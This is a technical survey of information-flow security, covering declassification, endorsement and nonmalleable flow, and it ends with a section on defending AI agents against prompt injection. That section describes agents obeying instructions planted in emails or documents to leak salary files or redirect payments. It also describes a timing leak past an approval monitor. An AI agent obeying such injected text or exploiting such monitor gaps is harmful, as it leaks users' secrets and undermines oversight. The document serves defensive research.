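An attacker who enters 52 and one who enters 90 put different figures in the official file, so the program fails. If it endorses `form_bob` first, attacks that enter other figures are irrelevant in a run where the figure is 52, so the program passes. A program that endorses the correction only if the visitor ticks an untrusted box also fails, because it has not endorsed the visitor's control over whether the file changes.

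### What the type rules guarantee

The type rules are close to those that Myers and colleagues gave for declassification and endorsement. Askarov and Myers proved that any program that type-checks, even one that runs forever, satisfies the progress-insensitive version of robustness with endorsements. They state that the rules also enforce robustness for integrity. The proof in the 2011 paper also covers a broader class of attacks, defined by their effects. An attack in this class may not change trusted data, and the attacker may learn nothing from it except that execution reached it.

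The rules don't enforce the progress-sensitive version. Askarov and Myers point to other work that adapts rules of this kind to account for progress, but their own theorem doesn't cover leaks that occur when a program hangs. Such leaks can be large. This server contains no `declassify` and passes the rules:

```
n := 0
while true do
    published := n
    while n = salary_carla do skip
    n := n + 1
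```

If Carla earns 70, the server publishes the numbers from 0 to 70 and then hangs, so anyone who watches learns her exact salary. The progress-insensitive condition accepts the program because each output reveals only that the server hasn't hung yet. The leak takes one output per candidate, so learning a long random password this way would take as long as guessing it. Banerjee and colleagues' checker forbids the inner loop, so it would reject the server.

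## 2017 onwards: Nonmalleable information flow, which also restricts endorsement

An attacker can change secret, untrusted data but can't read it. The rules of Myers and colleagues, and later those of Askarov and Myers, let a program endorse such data as long as the attacker didn't influence the decision to endorse it. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) showed that this is dangerous, because the attacker can copy another secret into that data and the program then treats the copy as the attacker's own input.

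### Three attacks through endorsement

Their first example is a password checker:

```
check_password(guess):
    endorsed := endorse(guess, trusted)
    result := (endorsed = password)
    return declassify(result, public)
```

The stored password is secret and trusted. The programmer has labeled `guess` as secret and untrusted, which looks sensible because a correct guess is the password. The program has to endorse the guess because the rule for `declassify` accepts only trusted data. But other code in the system, whether faulty or malicious, can make this call:

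```
check_password(password)
```

The call moves a secret, trusted value into a secret, untrusted parameter, which the flow rules allow. The comparison succeeds, so an attacker who doesn't know the password logs in.

The second example is a sealed-bid auction, run by an auctioneer whom Alice and Bob both trust. Each bid has such a strict label that neither bidder can read it unless both agree to release it. Alice bids 100. The auctioneer endorses her bid, so that she can't change it later on her own, and sends it to both bidders, still sealed. Bob then submits

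```
bob_bid := alice_bid + 1
```

The result is as secret as Alice's bid and carries only Bob's integrity, so the flow rules allow the assignment. The auctioneer endorses 101, declassifies both bids, and Bob wins. He would win by the smallest possible margin whatever Alice bid, without knowing his own bid. Nothing is wrong with the declassification itself, since both bids are trusted by then and only the auctioneer decides when to open them. Chong and Myers had justified endorsing a bid by arguing that the auction's security doesn't depend on the amount. That argument fails if one bidder can compute the amount from the other's bid.

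Cryptographers call this kind of change mauling. An encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn an encryption of one value into an encryption of a related value without decrypting it. Some schemes are malleable on purpose, so that computers can calculate with encrypted data, but a recipient can't be sure that a message encrypted this way is what the sender wrote. Mauling can also happen without encryption. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives the example of a Unix process that has permission to write to a file but not to read it, and can still blank out the file's first page.

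The third example is a program that Wittbold and Johnson published in 1990. It talks to two people, H, who may know secrets, and L, who may not:

```
while true do
    x := 0 or 1, chosen at random
    send x to H
    receive y from H
    send x xor (y mod 2) to L
```

Here `xor` gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 otherwise. Because x is random and L never sees it, the last line should hide whether y is odd. But H learns x before choosing y. To tell L whether Carla's salary is odd, H can send `salary_carla xor x`, which flips the salary's last binary digit whenever x is 1.

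| Carla's salary | x | y | What L receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 70 | 1 | 71 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 75 | 1 |
| 75 | 1 | 74 | 1 |

The random bit cancels out, so L receives 0 if the salary is even and 1 if it is odd. H can send the remaining digits on later passes through the loop. Rules that enforce robust declassification require the program to endorse y because y influences what it releases to L.

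All three programs pass the earlier type rules. Each endorses secret input as if the person who supplied it had created it without using any other secret.

### Transparent endorsement

Cecchetti and colleagues define an opaque write as a write to a place the writer can't read. Their remedy, transparent endorsement, lets a program endorse input only if its provider could have seen everything the input depends on.

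To check this, they compare the two halves of a label. The secrecy half states whose authority someone needs to read the data, and the integrity half states whose authority someone needs to influence it. Endorsement is safe if everyone who could have influenced the data could also read it. In the auction, Bob can write his bid on his own, but reading it takes the authority of both bidders, so the auctioneer must not endorse it.

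Robust declassification depends on the same comparison. If someone can influence data without being able to read it, declassifying the data may give that person a secret of their choice. Chong and Myers were already making this comparison when they turned the list of people who may have influenced a value into a list of readers. With a single attacker and two labels of each kind, the two conditions together give this result:

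| Label | May the program declassify it? | May the program endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, trusted | Yes | Already trusted |
| Public, untrusted | Already public | Yes |
| Secret, untrusted | No | No |

Earlier rules let a program endorse secret, untrusted data and then declassify it. Under the new rules such data can never be endorsed or declassified, and Cecchetti and colleagues proved that changing it never affects anything public or trusted.

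The payroll program can still endorse Bob's salary correction, which is secret and which Bob typed into an online form, if the correction's label lets Bob read it. If Bob is the attacker, the correction is public and untrusted because he can read it, so the program may endorse it. If Alice is the attacker, the correction is secret, but she could not have influenced it as long as only Bob can fill in his form. The same kind of label would repair the password-update procedure of Myers and colleagues, which endorsed passwords that were both secret and untrusted.

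Transparent endorsement also settles the question of symmetry that Myers and colleagues left open in 2006, because it makes endorsement depend on confidentiality just as robust declassification makes declassification depend on integrity.

### The typing rules

In the rules, a label is a pair (R, W), where R is the authority needed to read the data and W is the authority needed to influence it. The notation p ≥ q means that p has at least the authority of q, p ∧ q is the combined authority of p and q, and p ∨ q is a requirement that either can meet alone.

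Suppose `declassify` changes a label from (R′, W) to (R, W). The rule has three conditions:

- The integrity half W stays the same.
- pc → (R, W). This is the usual check that the decision to reach this line may flow to the result.
- R ∧ W ≥ R′. Anyone who can read the data under the new label, and could have influenced it, must have been able to read it before.

Suppose `endorse` changes a label from (R, W′) to (R, W). The conditions mirror those for `declassify`:

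- The secrecy half R stays the same.
- pc → (R, W).
- W′ ≥ W ∨ R. Anyone who could have influenced the data under the old label must be able either to influence it under the new one or to read it.

Cecchetti and colleagues also include the pc in the third condition of each rule, but they note that the first two conditions make this redundant.

In the auction, Bob's bid has R = Alice ∧ Bob and W′ = Bob, and the auctioneer wants to raise its integrity to W = Alice ∧ Bob. The third condition requires Bob to have the combined authority of Alice and Bob. He doesn't, so the compiler rejects the endorsement. If the bid's label lets Bob read it, then R = Bob, and the condition becomes Bob ≥ (Alice ∧ Bob) ∨ Bob, which holds because Bob meets the second alternative.

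| Input to endorse | Who may have influenced it | Who can read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guess, labeled secret | Anyone | Only the password system | Reject |
| Password guess, labeled public | The user | Anyone, including the user | Accept |
| Bob's bid, sealed from both bidders | Bob | Alice and Bob together | Reject |
| Bob's bid, readable by Bob | Bob | Bob | Accept |
| y in Wittbold and Johnson's program | Anyone | H | Reject |

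The endorsement rule makes the programmer choose a label that lets the provider read the input, and the ordinary flow rules then catch the copy. If Bob can read `bob_bid`, then `bob_bid := alice_bid + 1` moves Alice's secret to a variable Bob can read, which those rules already forbid. If the guess is public, so is the parameter of `check_password`, and no code can pass the password to it. Kanniwadi and Myers point out that, oddly, the stricter secrecy label made the auction less secure.

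The result for Wittbold and Johnson's program depends on how we label y. Cecchetti and colleagues assume that neither H nor L is trusted, so L may have influenced y without being able to read it. If y were instead labeled as influenced only by H, the condition would be H ≥ W ∨ H, and the endorsement would be allowed. This is reasonable if the secret is H's own, because H can read everything that went into y.

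Transparent endorsement doesn't limit what people can do with input they are allowed to choose. The payroll program that endorses a visitor's choice of group still meets the condition, because the visitor can read that choice, so visitors can use the program to learn each salary. Someone trying to log in can also keep guessing passwords.

### Why the new conditions compare four runs

Robust declassification compares four runs of a program, rather than the two that noninterference compares, because two runs with different secrets show that the program releases something but not whether an attacker influenced the release. Transparent endorsement also compares four runs, with the roles of secret and attack swapped. Two runs with different attacks and the same secret show whether the attacker's input reached trusted data, and repeating both attacks with a different secret shows whether that depends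 on the secret.

Suppose that Alice bids either 100 or 200. Bob's code either adds 1 to her bid or simply writes 101.

| Alice's bid | Bid endorsed if Bob's code adds 1 to hers | Bid endorsed if Bob's code writes 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 200 | 201 | 101 |

If Alice bids 100, both attacks put the same number into trusted data. If she bids 200, they put in different numbers, so her secret affects how much control Bob has. Transparent endorsement forbids this. In its simplest form, it requires that for all starting states s₁ and s₂ that differ only in their secrets, and all attacks a and a′,

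C[a](s₁) ≈ₜ C[a′](s₁) implies C[a](s₂) ≈ₜ C[a′](s₂),

where ≈ₜ means "has the same trusted data as". If Bob's code could write only numbers that Bob already knew, two attacks would give the same result in both rows or different results in both rows.

| Condition | Runs | Runs that should look the same | Repeated with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference for secrecy | 2 | Different secrets, judged by public data | Nothing |
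| Robust declassification | 4 | Different secrets, judged by public data | Another attack |
| Transparent endorsement | 4 | Different attacks, judged by trusted data | Another secret |
| Nonmalleable information flow | 4 | Both kinds of pair | Both |

The two middle conditions require the runs in the third column to look the same in the repetition only if they looked the same the first time.

These simple versions of the two conditions don't work for programs that use both operators, because an endorsement lets an attacker influence later declassifications and a declassification lets a secret influence later endorsements. Cecchetti and colleagues could therefore guarantee robust declassification only for programs without `endorse`, and transparent endorsement only for programs without `declassify`.

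Nonmalleable information flow combines robust declassification and transparent endorsement by comparing the runs step by step. At each public, trusted event, the condition for robust declassification must hold if the two attacks have so far produced the same trusted data. The condition for transparent endorsement must hold if the two secrets have so far produced the same public data. For example, attackers who guess 1234 and 4821 cause the password checker to endorse different values, so the definition doesn't require their guesses to have the same effect on the answer. Askarov and Myers similarly excluded attacks that led to a different endorsed value. Every program that passes the type rules satisfies the combined condition, even if it both declassifies and endorses data.

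Clarkson and Schneider had introduced the term k-safety for conditions whose violation can be shown with k unfinished runs. Noninterference is a 2-safety condition. Cecchetti and colleagues reformulated robust declassification in terms of unfinished runs, so that it and the two new conditions are all 4-safety. They describe these as the first information-security conditions characterized as k-safety with k greater than 2. Logics that reason only about pairs of runs can't express them.

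One complication is that an attack can fail because of the attacker's own choice. Suppose a visitor gives the program two sealed envelopes, and the program returns the first if Carla earns more than 60 and the second otherwise. The program's choice of envelope is trusted, but the contents aren't. The visitor learns whether Carla earns more than 60 only if the envelopes contain different notes. A plain four-run comparison would reject the program because one attack reveals the secret and another doesn't. Cecchetti and colleagues consider the program acceptable because the visitor can't change what it releases. They call the attack with identical notes inept, and they exclude such attacks with a definition that has six conditions.

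### Checking programs in Haskell

To test the rules on real code, Cecchetti and colleagues added them to Flame, a library and compiler plugin for Haskell. The type of each protected value includes its label and the pc. The types of `declassify` and `endorse` include the conditions from the typing rules, so the compiler rejects programs that violate them.

The paper gives two functions with which the auctioneer could receive a bid. The compiler accepts the first, which takes a bid that its sender can read. It rejects the second, which takes a bid that nobody can read without also having the other bidder's authority.

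They also adapted an existing web application in which users create, fetch and delete shared memos. The user name and password guess arrive with the label of a client who hasn't yet logged in. This client could have written them and can read them, so the server may endorse them. The server then looks up the correct password, compares it with the guess and declassifies the result. Because the compiler does the checking, the main burden is the programmer's work in labeling the data. Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that the approach appears practical, but a single small application is limited evidence.

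### Programs that change who trusts whom

In the 2017 language, trust between people is fixed before a program starts. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) deals with programs that change it while they run. A program can execute a statement such as

```
assume (Bob ≥ Alice) in ...
```

and then, inside that block, treat Bob as having Alice's authority. Two conditions restrict the statement. The pc must have enough integrity to speak for Alice, so that Bob can't grant himself her authority. Bob must also be trusted enough to protect Alice's secrets. A function that passes one of Alice's secrets to Bob therefore uses two of these statements. The first lets Bob speak for Alice, and the second gives him her authority to read. Only code that already speaks for Alice may call the function, since otherwise Bob could use it to read all her secrets.

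Whom a person trusts may itself be secret. Suppose Alice sends her friends a link that gives access to a photo. Each friend who opens the link reveals to the company hosting the photo that they know Alice. The calculus therefore labels trust relationships as it labels other data. If Alice's trust in Bob is secret, a program normally has to declassify it before using it to give Bob access to anything.

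One of the paper's worked examples is a commitment scheme, which bidders could use to run a sealed-bid auction without an auctioneer. Alice sends Bob a commitment to a value and reveals the value later. Bob must not be able to learn the value early or open a value Alice never committed to, and Alice must not be able to change the value after Bob receives the commitment. In the calculus, each function has a pc label that restricts who may call it, which stops Bob from using Alice's operations.

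The paper guarantees noninterference for code that runs in untrusted contexts and robust declassification for code that runs in more trusted ones, but it doesn't guarantee transparent endorsement. Cecchetti and colleagues had found that all three of their attacks passed the type rules of the 2016 version. The 2021 version adopts some of their changes to the type system, but its conditions on `assume` still restrict only who authorizes the new trust and who receives it, not how secret the affected data may be. A password system could therefore declare that it trusts a user's input and then accept a guess with the same secrecy as the password, which is the endorsement that made the first attack possible.

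DFLATE, by Gollamudi and colleagues, extends this calculus to distributed programs that use enclaves, which are protected areas where code can run on a computer that the code's owner doesn't trust. A program that sends a message only if Carla earns more than 60 reveals information about her earnings by sending it, so DFLATE also uses the pc to restrict communication. The secrecy half of a label corresponds to an encryption key and the integrity half to a signing key. A released value also carries certified evidence of the trust that justified its release. In the 2021 calculus, by contrast, an attacker can't see this evidence in the output and can at most infer that the trust exists.

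### Comparing attackers instead of runs

Kanniwadi and Myers object to two features of the 2017 definition. First, it depends on recording each declassification and endorsement as an event. If the insecure auction were changed to always return 0, nobody could gain anything by mauling a bid, but the 2017 definition would still reject the program because it contains the endorsements. Second, the definition excludes inept attacks in a complicated way.

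Their alternative comes from cryptography, where researchers often define a system as secure if a powerful attacker can achieve nothing that a weaker one couldn't. The powerful attacker is called real and the weaker one ideal. For every real attacker, there must be an ideal attacker who produces the same behaviour, which includes both the program's trusted outputs and whatever the attacker reveals. Different limits on the ideal attacker give the familiar conditions:

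| Condition | Ideal attacker's power to change untrusted data | Ideal attacker's power to read public data |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | None | None |
| Robust declassification | None | Full |
| Transparent endorsement | Only to values the attacker supplies | None |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Only to values the attacker supplies | Full |

The insecure auction fails the last condition because a real Bob can write `alice_bid + 1`, but an ideal Bob has to supply a number without knowing Alice's bid.

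Inept attacks no longer need special treatment. In the following program, s is secret, and u₁ and u₂ are untrusted and start at 0:

```
if s then published := u₁ else published := 1 - u₂
```

An attacker who does nothing sees 0 if s is true and 1 if it is false, and so learns s. An attacker who sets u₁ to 1 sees 1 in both cases and learns nothing. A plain four-run comparison would reject the program because of the second attack. The program satisfies robust declassification under the new definition, because an attacker who only watches learns s and can then imitate any other attacker, including one who learns nothing.

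Kanniwadi and Myers also proved a stronger result about programs that satisfy their type rules. Against such a program, a real attacker can do no more than an ideal attacker who interacts with it only at declassifications and endorsements. The ideal attacker may choose a value that the program is about to endorse and read a value that the program has just declassified. A reviewer can therefore work out what attackers can achieve by studying only the declassifications and endorsements. The result holds for every attacker who can read whatever they can write, so it covers a dishonest Alice as well as a dishonest Bob. Kanniwadi and Myers checked all their proofs in about 5,000 lines of Rocq, a proof assistant.

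Their result also helps explain why Viaduct, an earlier system, works. Viaduct compiles a single program into a distributed one, in which people who don't trust each other use cryptography to compute a result together. Its source language restricts declassification and endorsement in a similar way. It also allows branches only on public, trusted data, so a Viaduct program can't contain a statement such as `if salary_carla > 60`. Kanniwadi and Myers's rules allow branches on secret and untrusted data.

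Their theorem treats two runs as equivalent if they match until one stops making progress, so it doesn't cover a server that reveals Carla's salary by hanging after counting to 70. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* extends nonmalleable information flow to such leaks, but Kanniwadi and Myers note that its definition again relies on recording endorsements as events.

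## 2025–2026: Robust declassification against prompt injection in AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose their next step. An agent sends a user's request to the model, which returns an action such as opening a file. The agent carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the conversation so far, called the context, back to the model to get the next action. The functions an agent can call, such as one that sends mail, are its tools.

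A model's context holds the user's request alongside text from strangers, such as emails and web pages, and the model can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger puts an instruction in an email, for example, and the model may obey it as if it came from the user. An agent that reads email and can open private files has the same weakness as the payroll program that takes its list of employees from a public web page, because an outsider can influence what each one releases.

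### How an agent corresponds to a program

| In a payroll program | In an agent |
|---|---|
| A secret, trusted file | The same file, which the agent can open |
| Attack code in a hole | The text of a mail or web page |
| `declassify` | Sending a message based on the file to someone who may not read it |
| The program-counter label (pc) | The label of the model's context |
| `endorse` | Acting on something in a mail as if the user had written it |

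In an agent, the model decides what happens next, and anything in the context may affect that decision, so the context's label acts as the pc label. This label is the join of the labels of everything in the context, so it becomes secret when the agent opens the salary file and untrusted when the agent reads a stranger's mail.

When a program leaves a branch, the pc label returns to its old value, but an email stays in an agent's context for the rest of the conversation, so the context's label only becomes more restrictive. An agent that can't set emails aside will soon be unable to release anything.

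### Four runs of a mail agent

Suppose a payroll clerk asks an agent to check that the salary file lists all three employees and then answer a supplier's email about a delivery. The agent opens the file, reads the email and replies. The attacker writes the email and sees whatever the agent sends back.

Bob earns 50 in one version of the salary file and 60 in the other. The mail also has two versions. Both contain a question about whether Tuesday is convenient, but the second adds a request to forward the salary file. The attacker chooses the wording, so we assume the worst case, in which the model follows the request.

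| Mail | Attacker receives if Bob earns 50 | Attacker receives if Bob earns 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | "Tuesday is fine" | "Tuesday is fine" |
| Question and injected request | "Tuesday is fine" and the salaries 30, 50, 70 | "Tuesday is fine" and the salaries 30, 60, 70 |

The agent is not robust because its behavior reveals the difference between the files after the second mail but not after the first. The rule for `declassify` stops the leak because it requires a trusted pc. The file is trusted, but the pc is not, because the context that led the agent to send the file contains the mail.

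The rule also blocks "Tuesday is fine". The model wrote those words with the salary file in its context, so the reply is labeled secret and untrusted, and the labels don't show whether its wording depends on Bob's salary. Under the rule, the attacker receives nothing in any of the four runs, and the supplier doesn't get an answer.

This particular task is easy to rescue. The agent can answer the mail before it opens the file, or handle the mail in a separate conversation that never contains the file. The reply is then public, and sending it requires no declassification. Other tasks can't be rescued this way, because the mail has to influence the release:

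| Task | What the mail decides | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Send the average salary to an auditor whom the clerk names | Nothing | Yes, if the agent hasn't read any mail yet |
| Answer the supplier in a separate conversation | The wording of a reply that contains no secrets | Yes |
| Send a payslip to any employee who asks for one by mail | Whether a payslip goes out, and whose | No |
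| Send the auditor the figures she asks for by mail | Which figures go out | No |

Paying an invoice that arrives by mail raises the same problem for integrity. The payment should depend only on trusted data, but the account number comes from the mail.

### Enforcing the rule outside the model

One could instead try to train models to ignore injected requests. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Dongol adds that tests on known attacks can't show that a defence will stop every attack.

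Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) argue in *Conflux* that text alone cannot determine whether a release is legitimate. The head of payroll and an attacker could each write an email with exactly the same words, "send the salary file to the auditor". A fixed rule that sees only this text and the user's request must treat the two emails alike, so it either allows the attacker's release or refuses the legitimate one. The rule lacks the author's identity, which is the kind of information an integrity label records.

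*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the model in an AI agent should be treated as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and that separate code should check each action before it takes effect. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds a failure to control information flow in all of them.

### CaMeL and FIDES

The two best-known early systems of this kind build on Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and can only return values.

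In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. For the clerk's request, it might look like this:

```
staff := read_file("salaries")
complete := (count(staff) = 3)
mail := read_mail("supplier")
reply := ask_quarantined("Answer the question about delivery", mail)
send_mail("supplier", reply)
```

The model writes the whole program before the agent opens the mail. The injected request may change the wording of `reply`, but it can't add a line that forwards `staff`, so the pc stays trusted, as robust declassification requires. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Policies check these labels at each tool call, so a program that tried to mail `staff` to the supplier would stop at that line.

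FIDES, which Manuel Costa and colleagues introduced the same year, also labels data by trust and confidentiality and checks each tool call against a policy. It can hide untrusted values from the planning model and query them with a quarantined model. Hiding the values keeps the planning model's context trusted.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, compare the guarantees of FIDES and CaMeL. FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one particular agent loop, whatever tools the loop uses. The guarantee is weaker for secrets, because it ignores information revealed through the agent's decisions. For example, an agent that mails "hello" to a stranger only when Carla earns more than 60 would not violate it. CaMeL's design resembles the pc half of robust declassification, but it has no comparable theorem, and its designers call formalisation a "crucial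 direction" for further work.

Garby and colleagues also report that flow tracking in these systems fails at some of its boundaries and that the systems' deliberate relaxations are hard to audit.

Both systems did well on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks, such as banking and travel booking, and plants attacks in the data they read. CaMeL's designers discuss two injections that succeeded. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment following the instructions in a document, which the attacker had tampered with. The designers consider this outside the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack. FIDES's designers also consider two injections, including the one with the hotel reviews, outside the scope of their policies.

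### LLMbda and its theorem

Garby and colleagues present LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. One of its designers, David Sands, helped devise the four dimensions of declassification. CaMeL and FIDES build in the separation between two models, whereas LLMbda programmers create it with commands that send a prompt, copy the current conversation for temporary use (`fork`) and empty a conversation (`clear`). To read a mail safely, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy and asks the model about the mail there. It then returns to the original conversation, which never contained the mail, much as a program reaches the end of a branch.

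LLMbda directly applies the correspondence between context and pc. Each conversation carries the join of the labels of everything the program has sent to the model, and any code the model returns runs with this label as its pc. Code that the model writes after reading a stranger's mail therefore runs under an untrusted pc, whatever the code contains.

LLMbda also stops any run that tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch on a secret. Otherwise the conversation would become secret in a run that takes the branch and stay public in a run that skips it, so its label would reveal which branch ran. Fenton found the same problem with skipped assignments.

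Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the secrets are the same. Garby and colleagues therefore compare probabilities. Let μ₁(o) be the probability that the program finishes with the public result o when it starts with one secret, and μ₂(o) the same probability for another secret. Neither set of probabilities has to add up to 1, because some runs never finish. The two are compatible if there is a third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that

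μ₁(o) ≤ ω(o) and μ₂(o) ≤ ω(o) for every result o.

Suppose an agent answers "yes" or "no" or never finishes:

| Salary file | "Yes" | "No" | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob earns 50 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bob earns 60 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Bob earns 70 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

The first two rows are compatible, since ω can be 0.5 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", which add up to 0.9. The two agents could become identical if some unfinished runs finished. The first and third rows are incompatible because ω would have to be at least 0.5 and 0.7, which add up to 1.2.

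The main theorem is that two starting points that look the same to an observer always give compatible results. It applies to every program in the language that doesn't use `endorse`, including those that run model-written code. If all runs finish, the two sets of probabilities must be equal. If some don't, the gap between them (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most the average chance of not finishing. For the first two rows, the gap is 0.05 and the limit is 0.15.

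To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which replaces any computation with a dummy value as soon as its label becomes secret. This version finishes at least as often as the original and can't depend on the secrets, so its probabilities can serve as ω for both starting points. They checked the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. They also wrote the interpreter that runs the agents and calls the language model in Lean, and the theorem is about that same interpreter.

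### Explicit endorsement in LLMbda

An agent sometimes has to act on what it reads. In an example from Garby and colleagues, an agent sorts an email into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The email tool accepts only trusted subject lines, so the program endorses the category. With four categories, the sender of the original email can control at most two bits of the subject line.

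The `endorse` command leaves the secrecy label unchanged, and its result is never more trusted than the pc. If the model writes code after reading a stranger's mail, an endorsement in that code therefore has no effect. The rule of Myers and colleagues also prevents an untrusted pc from producing trusted data, but their compiler rejects the program, while LLMbda lets it continue with an untrusted value.

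LLMbda's second theorem covers programs that use `endorse`. In these programs, secrets still can't affect public results, whatever the attacker writes and whatever the program endorses. But endorsement lets untrusted data influence trusted results, so noninterference for integrity is guaranteed only for programs without `endorse`. An agent can still send secret data to the readers named in the data's label, such as a file to an auditor who may read it.

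None of this proves robustness, but Garby and colleagues propose a stricter command, `robust_endorse`, to stop one endorsement from leading to others. With the ordinary command, an agent can endorse an email and then ask the model to write code based on it. Because the context counts as trusted, the new code can endorse anything. The stricter command marks each value it endorses and cannot endorse a marked value again, and the model may not use the ordinary command in the code it writes.

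They give this command no formal definition of security and explain why one is difficult. Compare two programs, where u₁ and u₂ are untrusted:

```
if endorse(u₁) then endorse(u₂)
endorse(if u₁ then u₂)
```

Both produce the same value with the same label, but in the first one the attacker decides whether u₂ gets endorsed. A definition can separate them only if it treats the endorsement as an observable event. Garby and colleagues considered a definition based on what an observer learns, as in the work of Askarov and Myers, but believe that it fails for programs that use randomness. An encrypted value reveals nothing when a program endorses it, but it reveals information later if the program releases the key.

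The command also differs from transparent endorsement, because it doesn't ask whether the person who supplied the data could have read it.

To endorse only values from a short list, a program must endorse a copy of the untrusted value, compare the copy with the list, and use it only if it matches. Checking the untrusted value before endorsing it would make the pc untrusted, as in the embargo example. Endorsing the copy first should limit the attacker's influence to at most log₂ n bits for a list of n values, although Garby and colleagues have not proved this.

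### Results on AgentDojo

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in LLMbda and tested it on the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 tasks and nine attacks on each. The model writes a program for the task, as in CaMeL. But if a program fails on real data, the agent has to show the model the error, which may contain text from an untrusted file, so the context becomes untrusted. The agent therefore lets the model practise on invented data, where the tool that sends money does nothing. The agent asks for the final program after a practice run succeeds or the model runs out of attempts. The model also decides what to endorse at this stage, before the agent has read any outside data.

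They ran each combination three times with three language models, and reran CaMeL with two of them. Some CaMeL runs did not finish, so the totals differ.

| Agent | Language model | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 65% | 430 of 432 |
| LLMbda | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 (75%) | 63% | 432 of 432 |
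| LLMbda | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 59% | 432 of 432 |
| LLMbda without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 (63%) | 60% | 432 of 432 |
| LLMbda without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 (54%) | 56% | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 71% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 72% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 30% | 231 of 231 |
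| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 41% | 357 of 357 |

Turning on CaMeL's policies cut completed tasks by nearly half and stopped every attack that finished running. The LLMbda agent always enforces its policies and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off. But LLMbda's policies are somewhat looser than CaMeL's, so the difference in completed tasks can't be attributed to the two designs alone. The figures without attacks also have margins of error of around 20 percentage points because there were only 16 tasks.

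Much of the high resistance comes from planning in advance. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needs an action that no sensible program for the task would include, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary. Writing the program before reading untrusted data is generally enough to defeat these attacks. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels. Planning can fail too: for one task, CaMeL wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions a file contained, and the attack succeeded when the policies were off.

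Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent, out of 1,296 runs, involved GPT-5.2 and the same pair of task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The program endorses the account number and amount because the user asked it to follow the file. Similarly, when the shop endorses a customer's choice, qualified robustness accepts every value the customer might pick. A short list of permitted values doesn't suit account numbers, which can be almost anything.

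Without endorsement, the labels would block this attack along with the legitimate payment. The two models tested without it completed six and five fewer tasks out of 48, respectively. Garby and colleagues point to a similar loss in TypeGuard, another system that checks agents' programs. On AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace chat service Slack, turning on TypeGuard's policies reduced completed tasks from 15 of 21 to 8.

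### Approval by a person

Agents can also ask the user before they release something. Dongol's examples show that what the user approves matters as much as whether they approve. Suppose an agent may send mail only after the clerk approves a reply, but the approval applies to the mail tool rather than to that reply. The agent knows Carla's salary, and a stranger emails the model instructions to send it. If the model obeys after the clerk has approved a harmless reply, the agent sends the salary instead. This uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the clerk's reply.

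The repair is to approve one exact message, so the monitor blocks anything else. A small leak remains if the attacker can see when the agent's messages go out. Suppose the supplier asks how many boxes to deliver, and the clerk approves the reply "70". The injected instruction makes the agent try to send Carla's salary first. If she earns 70, the message matches the approval and goes out a step early. If she earns anything else, the monitor blocks it and the reply goes out at the usual time. The supplier receives "70" in both cases but can tell from the timing whether Carla earns 70.

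*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) lets an agent use an approval to release secret data only once, and only for the exact data, recipient and source versions approved. A separate check sets a minimum level of trust for each action, and the approval doesn't count towards it. The `declassify` rule of Myers and colleagues has the same separation, since it never raises the integrity of what it releases. Zhang doesn't claim to eliminate prompt injection. All 12 runs in the main set with real models were safe and completed their tasks, but 12 runs are too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

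*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the human operator among the weak points of any secure system, since users may approve requests they don't understand. Frequent requests make this worse because people tire of them.

### Separating who, what and how

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, start from the problem that labels only become more restrictive, so an agent that has read one stranger's mail may be unable to continue. In APPA, a blocked agent gets a list of permitted ways to proceed. Citing robust declassification, they divide the exceptions into separate mechanisms:

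- Who: an authority approves one exact tool call. This can be a person, a fixed rule or a second language model, and each authority has a limit on what it may approve.
- What: trusted code produces a cleaned copy of the data, for example with names and account numbers removed.
- How: trusted code gives a label to data that arrived without one. A ceiling set in advance limits how trusted or how public the label can be.

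The last of these differs from the "how" that Sabelfeld and Sands left out of their taxonomy, which concerned the means of release.

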